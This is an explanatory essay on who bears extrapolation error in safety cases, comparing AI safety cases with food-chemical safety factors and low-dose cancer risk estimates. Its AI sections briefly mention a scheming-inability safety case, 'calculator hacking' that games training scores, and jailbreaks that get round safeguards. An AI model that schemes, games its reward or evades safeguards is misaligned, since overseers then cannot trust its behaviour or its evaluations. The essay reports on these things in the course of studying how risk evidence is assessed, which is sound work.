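# Who bears the burden of extrapolation error in safety cases

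## What a safety case extrapolates, and what it means to carry the error

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for reactors and railways, and since 2024 researchers have been adapting the format to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Regulators accept arguments with a similar structure for food chemicals and new medicines, though usually under other names.

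Almost all of these arguments extrapolate beyond what anyone has measured. A toxicologist has results from a few hundred rats and needs to estimate the risk to everyone who eats the food. An AI developer has run a thousand test queries and expects a billion real ones. The extrapolation error is the difference between the predicted risk and the actual risk. One way to deal with it is to argue from a deliberately pessimistic estimate instead of the most likely one. Whether that is worth doing depends a good deal on who bears the consequences when the estimate is wrong: the developer, the regulator, the user, or members of the public who never chose to be involved.

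### The parts of the argument, and where it came from

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", if possible as a number. In the paper's example, a developer has to show that the yearly chance of its system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The argument is the chain of claims that leads to the objective, and the evidence (test results, expert judgement, outside attempts to break the system) supports the most basic claims in that chain. The scope lists the conditions under which the case holds, such as which version of the system it covers, who may use it, what safeguards are running and for how long. Scope matters most for extrapolation because it sets how far beyond the evidence the conclusion is meant to apply.

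The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale plant, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Regulators had previously checked plants against prescribed rules. Under the new approach, they set goals and left operators to show how they met them, reasoning that the people running a fast-changing technology know it best. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that good evidence for the method's effectiveness is lacking. They also note that a review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

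Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the idea to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Some people from the older tradition think the idea has been applied badly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. They complain that AI developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it at release. If they are right, an AI safety case depends far more on extrapolation from tests than an aircraft's does.

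### What lies between the evidence and the claim

The simplest extrapolation is in number, from a thousand trials to a million uses. Toxicologists also extrapolate from high doses to low ones and from animals to people. Drug developers face a similar problem when they test on healthy volunteers, who differ from old and sick patients. AI developers sometimes test a smaller model and use the results to make claims about a larger one.

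A safety case also extrapolates over time. Clymer and colleagues tie a safety case to a "deployment window" and want regulators to reassess the system before the window is extended. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year's expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and the developer must write a new case once that allowance is used up. Actual practice has been looser. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models were not capable of scheming (covertly working against their developers), and said it expected the case to hold into the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research.

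How much a safety argument has to assume depends on what people can check. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) starts with existing systems whose behaviour is limited and well understood. Every model of such a system simplifies it, but engineers can measure the resulting error. When an existing system has too many possible situations to test, they can measure the error only within the tested range, and outside it the argument relies on the simplification. For a design nobody has built yet, the case relies on predecessors and accepted theory. For a system with no predecessors, which is how the paper classes artificial superintelligence, the simplifying assumptions themselves are disputed. A trained chatbot awaiting general release seems to belong with the existing systems that cannot be tested exhaustively.

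### Sampling error and model error

Extrapolation error has two sources. Sampling error comes from having few observations. It shrinks as observations accumulate, and standard statistical methods can estimate its size. Model error comes from assuming the wrong relation between the test and the real situation, for example that people respond to a chemical as rats do, or that users ask the same sorts of questions as testers. "Model" here means the assumed relation, not an AI model. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove model error.

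An OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, illustrates the difference with numbers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the replies to predict how often it would occur after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the scoring used in training. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the live product. If the environment had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Replaying ten times as many conversations in the same environment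 would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected the error caused by the mismatch.

People who must act on such forecasts can use several kinds of number. A best estimate is the central value, meant to be too low about as often as too high. An upper bound is a deliberately high estimate of risk, usually a 95% confidence limit; for a safe dose, the cautious figure is a lower bound. Regulators divide a measured safe level by a safety factor, such as 100 for chemicals in food, to allow for what they do not know. A safety factor looks much rougher than a confidence limit because it is partly a judgement about model error, while a confidence limit is calculated from the data and normally covers only sampling error.

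### A thousand clean trials

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials of a system and sees no failures. The observed failure rate is 0, so the usual best estimate of the true rate is also 0, which can be too low but never too high.

The upper bound is the highest true failure rate at which a clean run would still happen at least one time in twenty. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a shortcut, which is to divide 3 by the number of cases, provided there are more than 30. Drug-safety staff apply the same "rule of three" to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

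The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, so a rate of 0.003 would produce about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The trials cannot rule out that many failures at the usual level of confidence, though nobody is predicting them. A safety case that reported only "no failures observed" would not tell readers that 3,000 failures remained possible.

| Clean trials | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound | Failures per million uses at the bound |
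|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.03% | 300 |

The observed rate is the same in every row, so an argument that rests on it gives a developer no credit for running more trials. An argument that rests on the bound does, because the bound is worse when there are fewer trials.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that the real uses resemble them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) presents the multiplication for AI systems only as a first approximation that assumes independent uses and fixed conditions. Trials are often not independent, because test writers produce many prompts from one template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation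 of 0.1 between results within each template, a test set carries only about 29% of the information its size suggests, so the thousand trials are equivalent to roughly 290 independent ones.

A mismatch between tests and real use does more damage. Suppose a system fails half the time on one unusual kind of request and never on anything else. Such requests make up 1 in 10,000 test queries but 1 in 50 real ones. The failure rate in testing is then 0.00005, and a run of 1,000 trials has about a 95% chance of showing no failures. The failure rate in use is 0.01, so a million uses bring about 10,000 failures, more than three times the upper bound inferred from the clean run. If the developer runs 10,000 trials instead, there is still a 61% chance of seeing no failures. In that case the bound tightens to 300 failures per million uses while the true rate stays at 10,000, so the extra testing makes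 the developer more confident without correcting the error.

Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test queries to the real ones, a test that finds no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The two sets of queries can easily differ. Clymer and colleagues give the example of evaluators who put less effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than users collectively will. A developer that knows how the two mixes of queries differ can correct for the difference. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does so by weighting each failure by how much more common that kind of task is in real use than in the tests. The method bounds the chance of meeting a type of failure not yet seen, but it requires those ratios to be known and to stay under some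 fixed limit, which is hard to establish before an open-ended public release.

### Three things called a burden

People arguing about who should "bear the burden" of uncertain risks often confuse three burdens that can fall on different people. Whoever bears the burden of proof must produce evidence, and loses the decision if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of caution is the loss from overestimating the risk, such as delayed products and forgone benefits. The burden of harm is the loss from underestimating it.

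A regulator might ask a company to show that its AI agent will not leak medical records, which puts the burden of proof on the company. If the company overestimates the risk and holds the product back for a year, it loses sales, and clinics lose the staff time the product would have saved. If it underestimates the risk, the harm falls on the patients whose records leak, who may never have heard of the product. Liability rules can make the company compensate those patients for part of the harm.

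A safety case places the burden of proof on the developer more or less by definition. As Buhl and colleagues describe it, the system is assumed to be unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. They think this suits frontier AI because developers have better information than regulators and, being few and well funded, can absorb the expense of complying. That is a reasonable argument about who should gather evidence, but it does not settle who should bear the consequences of mistakes. Even if a company meets its burden of proof with a case that every reviewer accepts, the harm from an honest extrapolation error will still fall on outsiders.

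The choice between a best estimate and an upper bound also shifts the burden of proof, often implicitly. If a rule uses best estimates, a developer with ten clean trials passes as easily as one with ten thousand, and a doubter would have to find the failures. The developer with ten trials fails under a rule that uses upper bounds, because their bound is 26%. Using upper bounds does cause some needless caution. In drug safety, for example, the rule of three can overstate a side effect's frequency just because the trial was small.

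Both kinds of harm can also affect the public. Barrett and colleagues consider a proposed treaty banning the development of superintelligence. A government that wrongly signs forgoes economic, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that stay out, while one that wrongly declines risks human extinction. They note that a country could later reverse either decision, by withdrawing from the treaty or by signing it. Nobody could correct the error after extinction, however, so the two errors differ in reversibility as well as size.

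### How cautious an estimate should be

If the losses from estimating too low and too high can be measured in the same units, there is a simple answer to how far above the best estimate a figure should be. Suppose the true risk is uncertain, everyone accepts the same probability distribution for it, and someone has to name an estimate. Each unit by which the estimate is too low causes a loss of U, and each unit by which it is too high causes a loss of O.

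Now raise the estimate by a small step. If the true risk lies above it, the step saves U per unit. If the true risk lies below it, the step wastes O per unit. Write F for the probability that the true risk lies below the estimate. Raising the estimate pays as long as U × (1 − F) is larger than O × F, and stops paying when the two are equal, which happens at

F = U / (U + O).

Expected loss is lowest when the estimate is set at the U/(U + O) quantile, where U is the loss per unit of underestimation and O is the loss per unit of overestimation. If the two losses are equal, this is the median. If underestimating is 19 times as bad, so that U = 19 and O = 1, it is the 95th percentile. Anyone who insists on a 95% upper bound is therefore implicitly treating an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate of the same size.

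Now suppose a developer chooses the estimate and bears the whole cost of caution but only a tenth of the cost of harm. Its U is 1.9, so it will choose roughly the 66th percentile (1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66). It can do this without hiding anything or misreading the data, because it is minimising its own expected cost over the same distribution everyone else has.

Suppose that before the thousand clean trials, everyone regarded all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the trials, the 95th percentile is about 2,990 failures per million uses, nearly identical to the confidence bound. The developer's preferred figure is about 1,060. The median is about 690, so the observed rate of 0 is too low even for a party that minds overestimates and underestimates equally.

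The result depends on the ratio of the two costs. A developer that bore a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the cost of caution would again choose the 95th percentile. A regulator may have the opposite bias if the public blames it for disasters and hardly notices products that arrive late. If it bore all of U and a tenth of O, it would choose the 99.5th percentile, about 5,230 failures per million. The formula can represent both the developer's bias, which worries people who want developers held to upper bounds, and the regulator's, which worries people who complain of overregulation.

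Kaur uses similar reasoning for a yes-or-no decision to release a model, where the relative harm of an unsafe release and a needless delay determines how much evidence a clean test must provide. A regulator might consider an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and initially think the harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or half that. By Kaur's figures, it should ask for 9,204 clean trials. A party that feels only a tenth of the harm from an unsafe release would consider it only 10 times as bad as a delay, and half as many clean trials, 4,602, would satisfy it.

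The formula is an illustration that rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that harm grows in proportion to the error, so that being wrong by 2,000 failures is exactly twice as bad as being wrong by 1,000. Harm from catastrophes is not proportional in this way, and if it grows faster than the error, the right estimate is higher than the formula gives. The second is that everyone agrees on a probability distribution, which is often what is in dispute. The distribution in the example allowed only for sampling error. The system that failed on one unusual sort of request had 10,000 failures per million. After 1,000 clean trials, the calculation would have put the odds of a rate that high at about 1 in 23,000, and even the anxious regulator's 99.5th percentile would have been too low by almost half.

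## The hundredfold safety factor for chemicals in food

To set a limit for a chemical in food, toxicologists feed groups of rats different daily doses and look for the highest dose at which the treated animals do no worse than untreated ones. This dose is called the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. For about seventy years, regulators have extrapolated from such small animal studies to whole populations by dividing the NOAEL by 100. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. Regulators who use this method assume that the chemical is harmless below some dose, so they use other methods for carcinogens that they assume have no safe dose.

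### Where the 100 came from

Lehman and Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed the factor in 1954. Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, list Lehman and Fitzhugh's reasons: people might be more sensitive than animals, people differ from one another, some people are ill while laboratory animals are healthy, and the many chemicals in a diet might increase each other's toxicity. None of these reasons explains why the factor should be 100. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, call the number arbitrary, and Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, suspects it was chosen partly because people have ten fingers. An international expert committee on food additives adopted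 the factor in 1957, for use when there was no evidence to the contrary.

By the early 1980s, regulators were treating the 100 as the product of two factors of ten, one for differences between species and one for differences among people. Their reasoning no longer included the allowance for mixtures, but they kept the factor at 100.

Suppose the NOAEL in rats is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 10 for differences between species gives 5 mg/kg, and dividing by 10 again for variation among humans gives 0.5 mg/kg. For an adult weighing 60 kg, that is 30 mg a day.

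Regulators divide by a larger number when the evidence is weaker. If the 50 mg/kg came from a study lasting a few months instead of a lifetime, the FDA would have divided it by 1,000 when there were results in two species and by 2,000 when there was only one, according to Dourson and Stara. Our adult's limit would then fall to 3 mg or 1.5 mg a day. If even the lowest dose tested did some harm, the study has no NOAEL, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides that dose by an extra factor of up to 10. The European Chemicals Agency recommends an extra factor of up to 10 when the studies do not properly cover effects on children.

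For pesticide residues, the US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the EPA to add another factor of ten to protect infants and children unless reliable data show that a different margin would be safe. The EPA applied this factor when it assessed a single dose of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide. The lowest dose tested in rats, 1.5 mg/kg, still inhibited an enzyme that nerves depend on. The EPA divided that dose by 3 because the study had not found a dose without an adverse effect, by the usual 100, and by 10 for children. The result was 0.0005 mg/kg, or 1/3,000 of the dose given to the rats.

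### How a weak study raises the limit

Regulators split the 100 into two tens, which left no part of it for the chance that the animal study had missed a harmful effect. If a dose harms 10% of animals, a group of 10 will show no harm 35% of the time (0.9^10), and a group of 50 only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). The smaller study is therefore much more likely to result in a harmful dose being recorded as a NOAEL, and a higher NOAEL raises the amount of the chemical people may eat. Using the smaller groups saves the sponsor the price of 40 animals per group but exposes the public to a greater risk of harm that the study missed.

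In practice a study can miss more than this, because toxicologists usually test whether the treated animals did significantly worse than the untreated ones, which is less sensitive than checking whether any were harmed. If no untreated animals are affected, at least four in a treated group of 10 must be affected for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. A dose that harms 10% of animals will affect that many only about 1% of the time. In a group of 50, at least five must be affected, and the same dose will affect fewer than that 43% of the time.

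In Crump's example, treated rats average 18.4 g of liver fat and untreated rats 15.1 g, with a standard deviation of 10 g in each group. The difference is statistically significant with 100 rats per group but not with 25, so the smaller study could produce a NOAEL at a dose where the larger one would show harm. Crump called this a "topsy-turvy state of affairs" that penalised companies for running large studies. Regulators had to set minimum group sizes to limit the problem, and many companies tested exactly the minimum.

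In its *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) estimates that the effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10% for effects that an animal either has or lacks. The undetected effect could be larger in individual studies. Toxicologists can overrule the significance test, and many would be uneasy about a group in which two or three animals had fallen ill, but different assessors reach different decisions from the same data.

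Perchlorate, a rocket-fuel ingredient that contaminates drinking water, reduces the thyroid's uptake of iodide. In 2002 the EPA drafted a limit of 0.00003 mg/kg a day from studies of rat pups. The US National Academy of Sciences preferred a study of 37 adult volunteers, only seven of whom had received the lowest dose, 0.007 mg/kg a day. Average iodide uptake in that group had not fallen significantly, although it had fallen in four of the seven. The academy treated 0.007 as a no-effect level and divided it by 10, since the data came from people rather than animals. The EPA adopted the resulting limit of 0.0007 in 2005. Two critics, Ginsberg and Rice, objected that the group was too small to show an effect, that the volunteers were healthy adults and that the dosing had lasted only 14 days. Massachusetts later divided by 100 instead and set a limit ten times lower. The academy had a partial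 defence, since it counted a fall in iodide uptake only as a step towards an underactive thyroid, not as harm in itself. A larger group at the lowest dose could still have settled whether that dose reduced uptake.

The NOAEL method can also burden the sponsor. Crump imagines a company whose two-year study shows slight weight loss even at the lowest dose. The regulator rules that there is no NOAEL, so the company has to run a second two-year study at lower doses, which only confirms the trend already visible in the first. The second study delays the product by years without making anyone safer.

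### The benchmark dose

Crump proposed instead fitting a curve to the results at all the doses and reading off the benchmark dose, which is the dose that causes some small, fixed amount of extra harm, such as harm to an extra 10% of animals. The regulator then divides the lower 95% confidence limit on that dose by the safety factors. When there are few animals, the confidence interval is wide, so the lower limit is low.

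In a hypothetical study, the only dose tested, 100 mg/kg a day, harms 20% of the treated rats and none of the untreated ones. A simple model assumes that the chance of harm at dose d is 1 − exp(−qd), where q measures the chemical's potency. Under this model, the best estimate of the dose that harms 10% is 47 mg/kg, whether the 20% came from 2 rats out of 10 or 10 out of 50. But with 2 out of 10, the 95% upper bound on the proportion harmed is 51%, and putting that into the formula instead of 20% gives a lower limit of 15 mg/kg on the dose that harms 10%. With 10 out of 50, the upper bound is 32% and the lower limit is 28 mg/kg.

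| Rats per group | Harmed at 100 mg/kg | Daily limit for people, NOAEL method | Lower limit on benchmark dose | Daily limit for people, benchmark method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.0 mg/kg | 15 mg/kg | 0.15 mg/kg |
| 50 | 10 | 0.1 mg/kg | 28 mg/kg | 0.28 mg/kg |

The NOAEL column assumes that the regulator goes strictly by statistical significance. An effect in 2 of 10 rats is not significant, so 100 mg/kg becomes the NOAEL. An effect in 10 of 50 is significant, so the regulator has only a harmful dose to work from and divides by an extra 10. The sponsor who tested five times as many animals therefore gets a limit ten times stricter. Under the benchmark method, that sponsor's limit is nearly twice as high as the limit for the sponsor who tested 10.

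EFSA now uses the benchmark dose in preference to the NOAEL and strongly recommends it to companies that submit assessments. Its procedure averages over 16 statistical models instead of relying on one curve, so the lower limit on the benchmark dose also reflects part of the uncertainty about the curve's shape. More and colleagues keep the same safety factors as before and do not call for a general review of old limits set from NOAELs. They concede that with very poor data the lower limit may fall so far below the likely benchmark dose that using it seems unwarranted.

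The method allows for sampling error, but it allows for model error only in the shape of the curve within the doses tested, so it needs the factor of 100 as much as the old method did. Crump thought regulators would still have to specify how high the top dose should be and how many animals should receive it, because otherwise a study might miss an important effect.

The method also works only close to the tested doses. Crump fitted four curves to data on birth defects in rats exposed to a dioxin, and all four fitted well. Their lower limits on the dose agreed to within about 13% for a 10% extra risk, but differed more than a thousandfold for a risk of one in a million.

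### Whether 100 is enough

Because the number was arbitrary, researchers later tried to find out how well it protects people. Dourson and Stara, who worked at the EPA, tested the factor of ten for individual variation on 490 experiments that measured how steeply rat deaths rose with the dose. They calculated how much the dose that kills half the rats must be reduced to kill only about one in a thousand. A tenfold reduction was enough for 92% of the chemicals, and a 2.4-fold reduction was enough at the average slope. But laboratory rats are much more alike than people, and Dourson and Stara's rough figure for human variation was between 18 and 30.

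The tenfold factor for species did worse in these comparisons. For a set of metallic poisons, the toxic dose per kilogram was on average 12 times as high in rats as in people, ranging from 2.5 to 152. For single doses of six pesticides, the average was 11, so a factor of ten is close to a best estimate in such cases. Six comparisons of repeated doses, which are closer to how people are exposed to chemicals in food, gave an average of only 2.9. The extra factor of ten for short studies was the most generous, since 96% of the measured ratios between short-term and long-term safe doses were below 10, and more than half were 2 or less.

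So factors of the same size can give very different amounts of protection. People who find the system too strict have long complained that multiplying several cautious factors produces absurd caution. Their logic is sound if each factor is cautious to begin with. For example, if each factor of ten covered 95% of chemicals, and the two kinds of variation were independent and equally wide, the product would cover about 99%. But the factor for species, at least, does not seem to be that cautious.

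Martin and colleagues examined the product directly by combining data on 63 cancer drugs, given to both people and animals, with a database of how much healthy adults vary in their responses to chemicals. For a typical chemical tested in rats, their figures imply that a factor of about 15 would be enough, so 100 is nearly seven times too large. Yet 100 is too small for 15–20% of chemicals, and covering 95% of them would require a factor of about 330. By the formula in the previous section, a regulator who accepts the 80th to 85th percentile is treating an underestimate as four to six times as bad as an overestimate, compared with 19 times for a 95% bound. No regulator chose the ratio of four to six, which results from using a factor of 100.

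These figures are shaky. Doctors give cancer drugs to very sick patients, usually by injection and at doses high enough to cause side effects, conditions very different from eating a preservative. The human data leave out children and the ill. In other analyses that Martin and colleagues review, the share of chemicals for which 100 is too small ranges from under 5% to nearly 40%, depending largely on the analysts' choice of probability distributions. Martin and colleagues think it is impossible to say which way the choice of chemicals biases the results. They state more firmly that 100 was never meant to represent a worst case, despite the common belief that it does.

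The hundredfold factor most clearly falls short for newborns. Its standard allowance for differences in how people process a chemical is 3.2-fold. In data on 44 drugs, about a quarter of full-term babies under two months old, and 70% of premature babies in their first week, took more than 3.2 times as long as the average adult to clear half of a dose. No child older than two months took that long. Evidence like this supports an extra factor for infants but gives much less reason to apply one to a ten-year-old.

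### Replacing the default with data

Because the hundredfold factor is too large for most chemicals and too small for some, companies have a reason to find out which kind they have. In the early 1990s, the British toxicologist Renwick gave them a way to do this by splitting each factor of ten into two parts. One part covers what the body does to the chemical (how much it absorbs and how fast it gets rid of it), and the other covers how strongly the tissues react to the amount that reaches them. The usual split is 4 × 2.5 for the step from animals to people. For differences among people, it is about 3.2 × 3.2, after the International Programme on Chemical Safety modified Renwick's figures in 1994. A company with good measurements for any one of the four numbers can replace it and leave the rest at their defaults.

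If the maker of the chemical with a NOAEL of 50 mg/kg shows that people clear it as fast as rats do, the factor of 4 becomes 1, the total factor drops from 100 to 25, and the daily limit for our 60 kg adult rises from 30 mg to 120 mg. Data can also lower the limit, to the maker's disadvantage. Rats clear chemicals broken down by one liver enzyme on average 6.2 times as fast as people do. Replacing the 4 with 6.2 makes the total factor 155 and the limit about 19 mg. Another liver enzyme works poorly in some people because of their genes, and protecting 99% of them would require a factor of 52 instead of the default 3.2.

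Renwick had little data and based the allowance for differences in how people process chemicals on one artificial sweetener and six drugs in healthy adults. Renwick admitted choosing default values that multiply to 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants" (quoted by Martin and colleagues).

A company that suspects its chemical is milder than average has good reason to fund measurements that could lower its safety factor, while one that suspects the opposite can keep quiet and accept the default. If regulators lower the factor for the mild chemicals and leave it at 100 for the rest, the average level of protection falls, even though every individual change rests on sound data. A stricter default would weaken this effect, since more companies would gain from testing and fewer dangerous chemicals could remain under a default that is too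 low for them. Martin and colleagues argue for something close to this. They want defaults set at a reasonable worst case to give companies an incentive to produce better data, which they do not think the current defaults do. The drawback is that companies with safe products would have to pay for tests or accept needlessly low limits because other companies' chemicals might be dangerous.

### Who must produce the data

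The safety factors and the benchmark dose can't be applied to a chemical that nobody has tested. What happens to such a chemical depends on who has the burden of proof, which varies greatly between laws.

The burden of showing that a food additive is safe falls on the company, before it sells anything. The European Union keeps a list of permitted additives and adds a new one only after a safety evaluation. In the United States, the Food Additives Amendment of 1958 requires a company to show a reasonable certainty of no harm. FDA rules also make the hundredfold factor the default, so an additive may not exceed one-hundredth of the highest dose found harmless in animals unless someone submits evidence that justifies a different factor. The American system has a large gap, however, because it exempts ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, and companies have been able to make that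 judgement themselves without telling the FDA. In March 2025 the US health secretary told the agency to explore ending this practice.

The EU extended the same principle to industrial chemicals in 2007 with its REACH regulation, under the slogan "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, with more data required at higher tonnages. Registration does not mean the agency has approved the substance, and it examines only a share of the files in depth. To restrict a registered substance, the authorities generally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk, so doubts about what the company's evidence means often count in the company's favour. The European Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020 and has postponed it more than once.

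The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers industrial chemicals but not food additives or pesticides, started from nearly the opposite position. It let some 60,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without review. Before the EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without test results. Makers of new chemicals had to notify the agency but did not have to supply a minimum set of safety data, and they could start selling if the EPA took no action within 90 days. When the agency restricted a chemical, it had to choose the least burdensome measure that would control the risk. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. When a chemical's risks were unknown, these rules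 favoured the company selling it, and the people exposed to it bore any harm.

Congress rewrote the act in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before it goes on sale. It can order tests without a full rulemaking, and it doesn't weigh costs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. It no longer has to pick the least burdensome measure, and in 2024 it banned the one form of asbestos that American companies still imported. The law still doesn't require a minimum set of data on a new chemical, so EPA staff often have to predict its toxicity from similar substances. The agency also still has to justify restricting chemicals already on the market.

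The 2016 changes may not last in their present form. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists, doctors and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the act, arguing that doing so would expose children to more toxic chemicals (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections (Aidala, 2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*), so a different majority will decide what happens to any unfinished overhaul.

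## Cancer risk at low doses

US regulators have generally assumed that a carcinogen has no safe dose, so they estimate how much cancer a given exposure would cause and decide whether that is tolerable, rather than finding a harmless dose and dividing it by 100. Their evidence comes from doses far higher than the exposures they regulate. A standard cancer study has about 50 animals per group, and to detect an effect in groups that small, toxicologists choose doses that give tumours to a tenth or more of the animals. Regulators often act on lifetime risks between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

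Nobody can measure such small risks directly. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk of one in a million would take about three million animals with no tumours. In the 1970s the National Center for Toxicological Research, a US government laboratory, looked for a much larger risk. It fed a known carcinogen, 2-acetylaminofluorene, to more than 24,000 mice to find the dose that gives tumours to 1% of animals, known as the ED01. Liver tumours increased roughly in proportion to the dose. Bladder tumours stayed rare at the lower doses and then rose steeply, as they would if there were a threshold.

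The same chemical in the same mice therefore gave a nearly straight curve for liver tumours and a sharply bent one for bladder tumours. The ED01 study could trace those curves only down to risks of around 1%, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million level. Below that, the liver curve might have flattened, and the bladder curve might have had a slope too slight to detect. Even if all 24,000 mice had received one low dose and none had developed a tumour, the 95% upper bound on the risk would have been 125 in a million.

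### Extending the curve below the data

In 1961 Mantel and Bryan, of the US National Cancer Institute, proposed a way to set a safe dose without measuring risk at low doses. They took the 99% upper confidence limit on the tumour rate in a study and followed a deliberately shallow curve down to a risk of one in 100 million, which they called virtual safety. If none of 100 animals developed a tumour, the upper limit was 4.5%, and the virtually safe dose was the tested dose divided by about 8,000. If none of 1,000 did, the divisor fell to about 1,000. A company could therefore get a higher permitted dose by testing more animals, which the NOAEL method did not allow. The FDA proposed using the method for drug residues in meat in 1973 and later relaxed the target to one in a million. By 1979 it preferred a straight line, which is more cautious because it predicts higher risks than Mantel and Bryan's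 curve at very low doses.

The EPA settled on the linearised multistage model:

P(d) = 1 − exp(−(q0 + q1d + q2d² + …))

Here P(d) is the chance that an animal develops a tumour at daily dose d, q0 reflects the tumours that occur without the chemical, and none of the q values can be negative. The formula is based on the idea that a cell goes through several changes before it becomes cancerous, and the chemical may speed up any of them. At very low doses the terms with d² and higher powers shrink to almost nothing, so the extra risk is roughly q1 × d if q1 is above zero. The EPA used the 95% upper limit on q1 as its measure of a chemical's potency, as its *Comparison Of Cancer Slope Factors For Using Different Statistical Approaches* explains.

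In a hypothetical study with 50 rats in each group, no untreated rats develop tumours, 3 do at 50 mg/kg a day, and 11 do at 100 mg/kg. In the best-fitting curve, the linear coefficient q1 is 0 and the quadratic coefficient q2 is about 0.000025, so doubling a low dose quadruples the risk. But the data are compatible, at the 95% level, with a q1 as high as 0.00276. For someone who takes in 0.001 mg/kg a day for life, the upper bound on the risk is 0.00276 × 0.001, or 2.8 in a million, ignoring the differences between rats and people. The best estimate is 0.000025 × 0.001², about 110,000 times lower.

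One more tumour in the middle group would change the picture:

| Rats with tumours at 50 mg/kg | Best estimate of q1 | Best estimate of risk, per million | Upper bound on risk, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 0 | 0.000025 | 2.8 |
| 4 of 50 | 0.00085 | 0.85 | 3.2 |

The extra tumour multiplies the best estimate by about 34,000 and raises the upper bound by 14%. Even a regulator with no wish to be cautious might prefer the upper bound, because it depends less on one rat. The example is extreme. Nichols and Zeckhauser say in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that the EPA's upper limit is usually only two or three times the best estimate, though it is sometimes several orders of magnitude higher.

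The EPA now has a simpler method, which is to draw a straight line from the lower confidence limit on the benchmark dose to zero. In the three-tumour example, the lower limit on the dose that causes tumours in 10% of rats is 38 mg/kg, so the slope of the line is 0.1/38, or 0.0026, about 5% less than the old method gives.

### What the confidence limit leaves out

The 95% limit on q1 allows for sampling error. If the example had ten times as many rats and the same tumour rates, the upper bound would fall from 2.8 to about 0.9 in a million. But the calculation assumes that the multistage formula is correct. A log-probit curve, which toxicologists also use, fits the same tumour rates exactly, but at a dose of 0.001 mg/kg it gives a risk so low that no human population would ever have a case.

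Perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, shows the same problem as Crump's dioxin curves. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe an analysis that compared two options for each of three choices: a linear or nonlinear curve, rat or mouse data, and scaling the dose to people by weight or by surface area. The highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and they say current science could not identify the best one. Most of the caution in an EPA cancer estimate therefore comes from assuming a straight line, and using a 95% limit on the slope usually adds much less.

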